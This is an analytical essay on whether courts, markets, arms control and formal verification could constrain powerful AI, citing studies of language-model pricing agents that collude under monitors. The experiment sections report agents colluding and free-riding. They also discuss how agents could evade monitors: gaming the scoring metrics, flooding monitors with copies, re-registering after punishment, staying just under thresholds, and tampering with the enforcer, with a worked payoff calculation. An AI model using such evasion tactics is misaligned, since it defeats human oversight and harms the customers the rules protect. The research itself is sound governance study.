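Recent declines in democracy look more like Germany in 1930 than Germany in 1933. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks thousands of experts to score countries on hundreds of features of democracy. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), found that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. About 74% of people now live under autocracies, up from 50% in 2005.

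If every country counts equally, democracy has fallen about 10% from its peak, to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen by 30%, to its 1978 level, because several of the largest countries have become less democratic. Governments usually weaken democracy gradually, and 32 of the 44 censor the media. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, who edited the report, observes that today's decline is much slower and generally less violent than those of the twentieth century.

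For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not classify the United States as a liberal democracy. The country's score for how well the legislature limits the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century, while its score for elections stayed about the same. These scores are based on expert judgments, and experts can share a bias. If the judgments are right, Madison's design is failing at the point he relied on most. Congress's written powers did not change during 2025, but its members used them less.

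The damage is often reversible. Ten of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025 were recovering from an earlier decline, and Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. In the calculation about a machine's goals, the result depended on $c$, the chance of repairing an error at each step. For human governments, $c$ has been well above zero, even after dictatorships. Dictators grow old, quarrel with their generals and need other people's cooperation, but machines might remove all of these weaknesses.

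### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether American courts would limit what the government could do to a company that refused its terms. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US military on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its models.

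In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that permitted all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in the second. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply the models without restrictions.

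Anthropic refused. The government then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on the military or sabotage it. Hegseth used two laws to make the designation, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost every point. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, had given it no proper hearing first, and had broken the statute it relied on. The Pentagon's entire rationale was set out in a four-page memorandum, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked, but in her view it could not use national security as an excuse to retaliate.

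A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. In April the same court had declined to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

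Anthropic's lawyer had argued that a government unhappy with a product can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned that other American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

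Miller's side could reasonably cite this as a success, since a company sued the world's most powerful military and won one of its two cases. But the surviving designation keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, and the company estimates its losses in the billions of dollars. The judgment in San Francisco took six months, and AI companies released several new models in that time.

It is also unclear which party was checking the other. Someone who feared an unrestrained government would see a company resisting mass surveillance, while someone who feared powerful AI companies would see an elected government refusing to let a supplier decide how it fights. If Hegseth was right that other vendors had no such conditions, competition also made it harder for Anthropic to maintain its own.

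### Peoples who lost their power

Anthropic could afford excellent lawyers and had technology that the government still wanted. Hanson's retirees would have neither advantage, so the closest historical comparison is with groups that had lost military or economic power and could appeal only to law.

By Hanson's argument, the Cherokee did almost everything right. By the late 1820s they had farms, a written constitution, a newspaper and treaties with the United States that guaranteed their land. Then prospectors found gold in north Georgia. The state claimed authority over Cherokee territory and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in its courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee removed, did nothing to enforce it. In 1838 soldiers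 began forcing about 16,000 Cherokees west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

Katja Grace suggested that strong parties would hesitate to rob weak ones because each would fear being the next victim. Georgia's treatment of the Cherokee is strong evidence against relying on this. The state distributed Cherokee land by lottery to its white citizens, who don't seem to have worried that their own titles were less secure as a result. A clear line separated the people who could be robbed from those who couldn't, and a similar line might separate humans from machines.

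Hanson could fairly answer that Georgia had two sets of laws and that he wants one. He also warned on Overcoming Bias that residents of a democracy who prosper under its law might worry about many newcomers voting to overturn it. The Cherokee were in a worse position because only the newcomers could vote.

Congress later moved Native Americans closer to ordinary property law. From 1887 it divided tribal land into individual plots that their owners could eventually sell. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres that year to 48 million in 1934, as the government sold "surplus" land to settlers and many owners lost their plots through debt, unpaid taxes or fraud. Under ordinary property law, people can legally lose what they own if they are poor and the other side understands the rules better, and machines would presumably understand contracts far better than people do.

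Courts have revived some rights long after they were violated. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the US had taken from the Sioux in 1877 in breach of a treaty. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In 2020 the court held that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a reservation because Congress had never said otherwise. These rulings were possible because the treaties and the people who could invoke them still existed.

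In 1959 about 35% of Americans aged 65 or over were poor, and the figure is now around 10%, mostly thanks to Social Security, the public pension system. Law is only part of what protects these pensions. In 1956 the US deported Ephram Nestor, an immigrant who had once belonged to the Communist Party, and stopped paying his pension, although he had paid into the system for 19 years. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1960, holding that workers have no property right to their future benefits and that Congress can change them. Most pensioners are secure because they have political support that Nestor, once deported, lacked: they vote, their children would otherwise have to support them, and nearly every worker expects to become a pensioner.

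Private savings can also lose their value while the owner keeps every legal right to them. In Germany in 1923, debtors could repay old loans in almost worthless currency because courts treated one mark as equal to another. By November a dollar was worth more than four trillion marks. People who had lent out their life savings got back the sum they were owed, but it was not enough to buy a loaf of bread.

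For some groups, protection depended on a single decision. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas, defying the federal courts, used soldiers to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower sent paratroopers to escort them in. The courts had ruled for the weaker side, as in the Cherokee case, but this time the president enforced the ruling.

| Group | What others could gain by breaking the rule | Who could enforce it | Outcome |
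|---|---|---|---|
| English creditors after 1688 | Cheap money for the Crown | A Parliament that represented wealthy people like them | Secure, though lenders were slow to believe it |
| Cherokee in the 1830s | Land and gold | A president who wanted them gone | Lost their land |
| Black voters in Louisiana around 1900 | Control of the state | Federal troops, who had left | Lost the vote for decades |
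| Little Rock students in 1957 | Segregated schools | Paratroopers, whom the president sent | Went to school |
| American pensioners | Lower taxes | Voters who expect to retire | Mostly secure |

These cases aren't a random sample, and compassion influenced several of them. But the groups that were safe could usually count on enforcers who benefited from the rule, expected to need it themselves or answered to voters who did. A good legal claim didn't distinguish these groups from the ones that weren't safe.

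Machines won't expect to become human, so they have no obvious reason to feel about people as workers feel about pensioners. But each generation of machines might expect a more capable one to make it obsolete. It could then want a firm rule that newcomers must respect the property of those they overtake, and the same rule might protect people. This is probably the reading of the pension case most favorable to Hanson. It requires machines to see people as the first of many overtaken generations, whereas the settlers in Georgia plainly didn't expect to end up like the Cherokee.

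### Restraint among nuclear rivals

No court could enforce agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, but they still kept many of them. Starting in 1972, they signed a series of treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, with inspectors from each side watching the other. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today.

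Under missile agreements, each side could retaliate, and satellites and inspectors could catch most cheating. Agreements without those conditions worked much less well. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, and a laboratory is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Agreements about AI may fail in the same way wherever a violation would look like ordinary computing.

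Ukraine's experience is closer to the position people might be in. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the US and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have helped, but it had little else it could use to hold Russia to the promise.

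Arms control has needed constant renewal, even between equals. The US left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

The absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence than it looks. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through the 77 years since then would have been

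$$0.99^{77} \approx 46\%$$

A peace this long is therefore quite compatible with a risk high enough to make war likely within another century. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because if deterrence had failed, fewer historians would have survived to write about it.

### Human enforcers and stronger opponents

Nearly all of these institutions depended on people who might refuse an order. North and Weingast think the English Crown would probably have defeated its opponents if it had had a standing army to put down the first uprising, as the French and Spanish kings did. But a standing army is also made up of people who might refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces faced about 70,000 peaceful demonstrators and held their fire, and the government fell within weeks. A ruler whose soldiers were obedient machines would never have to wonder whether they would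 shoot, and a formal guarantee of the machines' obedience would make things worse for everyone else.

No court has ever had to restrain a party much more intelligent than its judges. The Cherokee faced opponents with greater numbers and better weapons, but they could read Georgia's laws and understand what the settlers wanted. Large organisations are a closer comparison, and the British East India Company may be the most extreme example. In 1803 this shareholder-owned trading company had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's.

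Parliament took from 1773 to 1858 to bring the East India Company under control. The company needed Parliament to renew its charter and, at times, to rescue it from bankruptcy, so Parliament always had something it could refuse to give. The people of Bengal had no such leverage over the company that ruled them. It kept collecting taxes from them during the famine of 1770, which killed perhaps several million people.

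## Experiments with AI agents under markets and rules

Researchers can put AI agents in a simulated market, change one rule and run the market again, which they can't do with historical cases such as the East India Company. In most of these experiments, the agents are programs built on language models. Each agent reads a description of its situation, chooses an action such as setting a price, sees the result and chooses again.

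*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, explains why rules between agents might matter so much. It suggests that general intelligence may first emerge from many cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. If a network could do everything people routinely do by dividing work like this, it would be what the paper calls a "patchwork AGI". No developer could test the whole network before release, because no developer would have built it as a whole.

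One proposal is to regulate the dealings between agents. Agents would trade inside a sandbox, a digital economy connected to the outside world only through monitored gates. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, a reputation, and a record of its actions that nobody could alter. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly. Circuit breakers would pause trading when activity rose suspiciously fast, as they do on stock exchanges.

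This resembles Miller's framework of small players who hold one another in check, except that somebody has to run the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate.

### When breaking a rule pays

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, reduce the idea to a formula. If $u_i(a)$ is what agent $i$ gets when the agents take actions $a$, an institution changes it to

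$$u_i(a) - S_i(a)$$

where $S_i(a)$ is a penalty for breaking the rules. If the penalty is larger than anything an agent could gain by breaking them, compliance is its best choice "regardless of internal preferences".

That formula assumes the institution catches every violation. Let $g$ be the gain from breaking a rule, $p$ the chance of detection and $F$ the penalty. Breaking the rule stops paying only when

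$$pF > g$$

The economist Gary Becker analysed human crime in much the same way in 1968. If breaking a rule is worth 10, the penalty needed to deter it rises quickly as detection becomes less likely.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 5% | 200 |
| 1% | 1,000 |

If the court also takes back the gain, the threshold at 20% detection falls from 50 to 40, which helps a little.

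A penalty works only if the agent has something to lose and cares about losing it. A fine of 50 takes at most 30 from an agent that owns 30. It also means little to an agent that has no use for money, so whoever sets the penalty needs to know roughly what the agent wants. The claim that agents will comply "regardless of internal preferences" is therefore too strong.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) also note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that when several agents drift into a harmful pattern together, it can be very hard to tell which of them caused it. If investigators can attribute only half of the violations they detect, the penalty in the example has to exceed 100.

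An owner can also retire a punished agent, change 1% of its parameters and bring it back under a new name with a clean reputation. If starting again costs 5, a caught agent loses 5 instead of 50, and the expected cost of breaking the rule is only 1. A bond avoids this because someone else already holds the money. But the bond would have to exceed 50 for every job in which an agent could gain 10 by cheating, and many small players couldn't afford that.

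Copies can also overwhelm a monitor by acting alike. Suppose the monitor can investigate 20 cases a day. If 100 copies break a rule on the same day, each has a 20% chance of being caught. If 1,000 do, the chance falls to 2%, and the penalty has to exceed 500 to deter them.

The mathematics also has a gap. Pierucci and colleagues show that no agent gains by breaking the rules alone, but agents that break them together may each gain more than any could alone. The coalition objection to Miller applies here.

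Rewarding confession is one way to improve detection. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering immunity to the first AI agent that reports a conspiracy. This might not work on two copies of the same model, since each could expect the other to make the same choice.

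### A written ban and an enforced one

The most direct test so far is in a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). It simulates two firms that sell the same two products. Each round, an AI agent at each firm decides how much of each product to make, and each product's price falls as its total supply rises. The agents can't talk to each other but can see the last 30 rounds.

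A 2024 experiment with older models had found that such agents tend to divide the market. Each firm leaves one product almost entirely to the other, so customers face a near-monopoly for each product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how much more firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than they would under ordinary competition. They used these measures to give every run a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

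The experiment had three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, each agent's instructions included a fixed ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a simple monitoring program checked the market every round. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profits, and suspended firms as a last resort. Firms that changed their behavior could earn back good standing. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each model paired with itself and with the others, for 90 runs in each condition.

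| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban did not reliably change the score. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, the score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforced penalties lowered the score for all six pairings.

The penalties didn't have to be severe by the standards of the earlier table. In the textbook version of this market, with one product and equal costs, two firms acting as a monopoly earn only 12.5% more than two that compete. A fine of 35% of profits cancels that gain if the monitor catches collusion about a third of the time. But the agents mostly did not comply from the start. The monitor acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the agents seem to have learned from repeated punishment.

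Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. The monitor based its fines on the same kinds of measurement that the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents might have learned to evade those measurements without treating customers much better. Agents in the third condition also received a notice every round telling them where they stood and how to recover. A ban with equally frequent notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

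### Warnings, hidden penalties and a new competitor

In a smaller trial, a warning did help. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. The price would be about 1.47 under ordinary competition and about 1.93 under a monopoly. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and not to do anything that undermined profitability. Each row of the table summarises seven runs.

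| Rule | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 6 |
| Penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 3 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 0 |

(The competitive price in the last row is about 1.38, because there is another seller.)

The agents were not told about the penalty. They saw only that their profits were lower than expected when prices were high, and their written plans contain no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. They therefore learned to respond to the penalty by trial and error. This is enough to curb overcharging, which an agent can do hundreds of times and learn from, but it would not prevent an act that an agent needs to commit only once, such as disabling its overseers.

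Adding a third seller was the most effective remedy, which is encouraging for Miller and Naam. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar effect in France, where three mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. However, Garra's entrant picked its prices at random, so the other two couldn't draw it into a tacit agreement, as they might a real competitor.

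The choice of instructions mattered even more than the penalty. When the instructions mentioned instead that a lower price usually sells more, the average price without any rules was 1.40, below the competitive level. Written instructions can evidently change what agents do when they shape how the agents pursue their goals. But the firm that writes the instructions also profits from high prices, so it has little reason to choose the version that helps customers.

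It isn't clear how much variety between agents would help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Some evidence suggests that agents collude less when they differ, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't find this. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average collusion score of 3.60 when paired with each other, compared with 2.93 and 2.80 when paired with copies of themselves. This gives some reason to doubt that models from competing companies will naturally keep one another from colluding.

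### Whether the agents were colluding at all

Agents can charge high prices without colluding. Members of a cartel keep prices high because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Agents that misjudge the market might charge the same prices without any threat of retaliation.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, told these cases apart by copying a running simulation, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers as far as possible, so differences between them came mainly from the price cut.

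Of nine pricing agents that received instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. It matched the cut in full, yet reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other agents followed crude habits. Expressing all prices in a currency unit ten times smaller shouldn't affect a sensible strategy, but it changed prices relative to the competitive level for six of seven sets of agents. Several agents also wrote about price wars they never fought, so reading an agent's reasoning is not a reliable test either.

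In a more worrying case, Tran and Yu trained one version of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each version then faced a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, although Tran and Yu had not trained them to collude. In the first pair, neither agent responded to a price cut, so undercutting the other was profitable. In the second pair, the agents matched price cuts, and in four of nine training runs they did so firmly enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

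A regulator who saw only prices couldn't distinguish the two pairs. The earlier trial also scored market outcomes, so its fines may have corrected bad habits more often than they broke up conspiracies. Better instructions might cure a habit, but agents with a working cartel have a reason to look for ways around the monitor. However, if the owners hand over the models, investigators can copy two suspected AI price-fixers and see what happens when one of them cheats, which they can't do with humans.

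### Who pays to enforce the rules

In all of these trials, the penalties came from outside, and the agents gave up nothing to impose them. But in Hanson's argument, the retirees are safe only if machines will punish other machines for robbing people, even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tests AI agents in a repeated game. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens, chooses between two groups, and decides how much to put into a common pool that benefits its whole group. Only one of the groups lets members pay to punish each other, and each agent has an incentive to leave that expense to someone else. In the 2006 human version of the experiment, most people first avoided the group with punishment, but nearly everyone eventually joined it and contributed almost everything they had.

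Some language models also cooperated well. However, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tended to free-ride, contributing little while benefiting from what others contributed. Tran and Yu cite another 2025 study that found models punish less when they reason. If this continued in more capable models, it would seriously weaken Hanson's case, because the machines best able to enforce the law would be the least willing to contribute to its enforcement. But these games have small stakes, and a machine whose own property depended on the law might behave differently.

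Agents can also ruin a shared resource without intending to cheat. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents fish from a simulated lake, where the stock recovered only if the agents left enough fish each month. Even the best model tested avoided a collapse in fewer than 54% of runs.

AI agents in marketplaces sometimes simply make bad judgments. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a 2025 simulation in which AI agents shopped for customers, the agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. A rule that held back all offers until a deadline might fix this without penalties.

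### Rules that cost more than they save

Enforcement can also reduce benefits without reducing harm. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of honest, opportunistic and hostile agents under different settings of taxes, audits, reputation and circuit breakers. They report that strict rules cut the agents' total benefit by 40%, from 181 to 109, while the average estimated chance that a completed deal was harmful stayed at 30%.

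That comparison is weakened by other differences between the groups. The group under strict rules had seven agents, including a hostile one, while the group without rules had five and no hostile one, and their payoffs also differed. Keeping the chance of harm steady despite a hostile agent might count as a success for the strict rules.

In tests that changed one setting at a time, raising the share of deals audited from none to half barely changed the chance of harm. Raising a transaction tax from zero to 30% nearly halved the total benefit and made harm slightly more likely. But most of these agents followed fixed scripts and couldn't change their behaviour to avoid a penalty, so audits couldn't deter them. The results therefore show the drawbacks of rules when agents don't respond to them. In a related simulation, where the standard for accepting a deal adapted over time, the chance of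 harm fell by 34% and the total benefit more than doubled.

One set of scripted agents stayed just below the level of harm that would have triggered a suspension. Their group had the highest total benefit of any group (355) but a 35% chance of harm, and it failed the safety criteria in every run. Real agents could learn to do the same wherever a fixed threshold separates allowed from forbidden behavior.

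Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret and change them, much as a tax authority doesn't say which returns it will audit. But people can't easily check whether a secret rule is fair. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made their whole rulebook public so that anyone could verify how the monitor reached a decision. Publishing the rules but keeping the timing of some inspections secret would be a reasonable compromise, although a clever agent could still learn a lot by watching who gets caught.

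### Agents that can reach the enforcer

In the market experiments, no agent could switch off the monitor, bribe it or rewrite its rules. The researchers controlled both $p$ and $F$, which an agent outside a laboratory might be able to change.

Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule, the chance of detection is 20% and the penalty is 60. The expected penalty is 12, so a sensible agent complies. If the agent can spend 3 on interfering with the monitor and cut the chance of detection to 2%, the expected penalty falls to 1.2 and the agent nets 5.8 by breaking the rule. The penalty would then have to exceed 350 to deter it, and a penalty that large could justify spending more on interference.

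Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, might take control of the systems that enforce the rules and use them against others. They also expect that a capable network could send its human supervisors more requests than they could examine.

Researchers could test some of this by giving agents a realistic opportunity to tamper with a simulated monitor. If the agents tampered, that would be strong evidence against relying on such a monitor. If they didn't, the result would be less informative, because the next model might find a method these missed. Models better than any used in the trials described here were already available by the end of 2026.

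The trials are also far too short to show whether competition erodes values. In the earlier example, where holding a value slows growth by 1% a period, the share of agents that hold it falls from 99% to about 98.8% in 20 periods. The governance simulations ran for 20 periods with five repetitions, which is too few to reliably detect such a small change. And in most of these experiments, no agent could multiply, buy out a rival or be replaced by a more profitable model, so the process Bostrom described could not begin.

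The pricing experiments represented customers with a formula in which demand fell as prices rose. These simulated customers couldn't complain, sue or vote, and they had no jobs to lose. An experiment on whether people keep their influence would need to include people and run long enough that the agents could do without them.

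## Cases that combine proofs with institutions

People have put money under rules that only a program enforces. Ethereum, which began in 2015, is a blockchain, a record of payments that thousands of computers keep in agreement without a central operator. It also runs smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out according to their code. No court has to order a payment, and normally nobody can stop one.

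### The DAO

In April 2016 the German company Slock.it released The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund with no managers. Investors sent in ether, Ethereum's currency, and would vote on which projects to finance. More than 11,000 people put in ether worth about $150 million, roughly 14% of all the ether in existence. Foresight Institute cites the spread of such organisations as a sign that civilisation rewards building entities that no person can corrupt. Under The DAO's terms, its code overrode any description of it in words.

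Investors who disliked the majority's decisions could leave with their share, but the code paid them before setting their balance to zero. On Ethereum, paying a program also makes it run, so an investor's program could respond to the payment by starting another withdrawal. Its balance hadn't changed yet, so it got paid again. On 17 June somebody exploited this to move 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million, into a separate fund. Programmers had publicly described this kind of flaw a week earlier, and Slock.it had replied that no money was at risk.

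An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that this wasn't theft because the code allowed it. That was consistent with the fund's own terms. Nobody had proved anything about The DAO, so its loss says little about verification. A proof would have needed a specification, for example that no investor $i$ ever receives more than their share:

$$\text{paid}_i \le \text{share}_i$$

The DAO's code would have failed it. But the terms allowed no specification separate from the code, and every program does what its code does, so by that standard nothing could count as a bug. Foresight Institute points out that people writing ordinary contracts can't spell out what should happen in every situation, so they rely on a shared culture to fill the gaps. The DAO's investors plainly thought they had an unwritten agreement not to take each other's money.

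The attacker couldn't withdraw the ether for about a month, which gave others time to debate a response. Ethereum's developers proposed rewriting the record so that investors could get their money back. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, 87% supported this, though holders of only about 5% of all ether voted. On 20 July most of the network switched to software that moved The DAO's money into a refund contract. A minority refused and kept the old record, in which the attacker still had the ether. Their version became Ethereum Classic, and anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned it in both versions.

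The minority that split from Ethereum to keep its history unchangeable left with a complete copy of the system, which few political minorities can do with a country. But the copy, Ethereum Classic, was much less secure than the original because it had too few supporters to protect it. In August 2020, attackers rented enough computing power to rewrite parts of its record and spend more than $5 million of its currency twice.

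The larger group didn't rescue everyone either. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a program on which 587 Ethereum wallets depended, locking up about 514,000 ether. Another change to the software could have released the money, but 55% of the vote in April 2018 opposed it. The locked wallets held about 0.5% of all ether, while The DAO's investors, whom the group did rescue, had owned about 14%. As with the pensioners and the Cherokee, a good claim seems to have mattered less than having allies among the people who could enforce it.

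### A loss that the checks didn't cover

Cetus, an exchange on a newer blockchain called Sui, lost about $223 million on 22 May 2025, although it had far more protection than The DAO. Several security firms had audited its code. Its programming language, Move, has a verifier that checks every program before the blockchain accepts it. It confirms that the program handles each type of data correctly and can't copy or discard a coin as if it were an ordinary number. Move also stops a program when an addition or multiplication gives a result too large to store.

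To work out how much a customer had to deposit, Cetus multiplied a number $n$ by $2^{64}$, which it did by shifting binary digits to the left. The result had room for 256 digits, so any $n$ of $2^{192}$ or more would lose its leading digits. Move doesn't stop a program when this happens, so Cetus relied on its own check. The check should have rejected every $n \ge 2^{192}$, but it rejected only

$$n > 2^{256} - 2^{192}$$

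which is close to the largest number that fits. The attacker chose an $n$ in the gap and got a claim on an enormous pool of money for almost nothing. Everything that Move's verifier had established was still true, because the attacker hadn't copied a single coin. Nobody had proved that the exchange charged the right price.

About a hundred organisations, called validators, run Sui. They refused to process payments from the attacker's accounts, which froze about $162 million. A week later, validators with 90.9% of the voting power approved a change that took the money back. The remaining $60 million or so had already moved to Ethereum, which Sui's validators don't control. They responded much faster than Ethereum did in 2016 because a small group could act together, but that group can also take anyone's money on Sui if enough of its members agree.

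### Britain's plan for gatekeepers

ARIA, the British funding agency, has tried to plan for proofs and institutions together. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within limits that people had agreed. For example, AI would use a model of an electricity grid, audited by human experts, to train a controller and prove that the controller was unlikely to cause a blackout.

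Dalrymple also hoped the plan would help rival countries reach an agreement. If scientists were convinced that this route would take less than 15 years and earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn along the way, those countries could rationally agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In his simplified model, success would turn the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will.

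Suppose a country gets 4 if both it and its rival use gatekeepers, and 3 if it races, whatever the rival does. If it uses gatekeepers while the rival races, it gets 0. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival cooperates. Using gatekeepers is then the better choice only when

$$4p > 3$$

or when $p$ is above 75%. These payoffs are invented, but they show what a technical demonstration can't provide. It could prove that gatekeepers work and still leave each country doubting the other.

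AI then improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning that gatekeepers needed. Dalrymple cancelled the award because he expected ordinary AI models to soon gain most of the necessary abilities anyway, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that events disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI "might not be made openly available".

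Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as its director. In May 2026 her new plan in *Safeguarded AI* moved the £18 million into open-source tools for modelling and proof. She judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and made societal resilience the aim instead. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. ARIA requires each team to state its assumptions and the attackers it expects, and a separate team attacks what they build. These requirements are sensible because many verified systems have failed because their assumptions were wrong.

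The change makes the programme much less dependent on diplomacy. Gatekeepers would have protected the world only if nearly every developer of dangerous AI used them, whereas a verified phone protects its owner even if no government signs an agreement. But the phone protects against fewer threats and does not limit what the most powerful AI systems do elsewhere.

### Who sets the specification

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (2024) offered £3.4 million, less than 6% of the budget, for research on how society should govern these systems. ARIA chose six teams. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is studying how to combine people's preferences about safety, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on public deliberation about specifications. Cullen O'Keefe's team is working on AI that follows the law.

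ARIA's call suggests extending risk curves, which engineers already use for nuclear power and aviation. A curve of this kind limits how often accidents may kill at least $N$ people. A common form is

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where $F(N)$ is the number of such accidents expected each year. $C$ sets the overall level of risk, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the curve stricter about disasters than about small accidents. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants uses $C = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 2$, so an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 2.5 million years. British regulators have called the same accident intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. A proof could show that an AI-run chemical plant met either limit, given an accurate world model. It couldn't show which country was right.

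Voting doesn't always settle such questions. For example, three equal groups might have to choose a tight, moderate or loose rule for DNA synthesis machines. The first group prefers tight, then moderate, then loose. The second prefers moderate, then loose, then tight. The third prefers loose, then tight, then moderate, because it thinks half-measures are worst. Tight beats moderate, moderate beats loose, and loose beats tight, each by two groups to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

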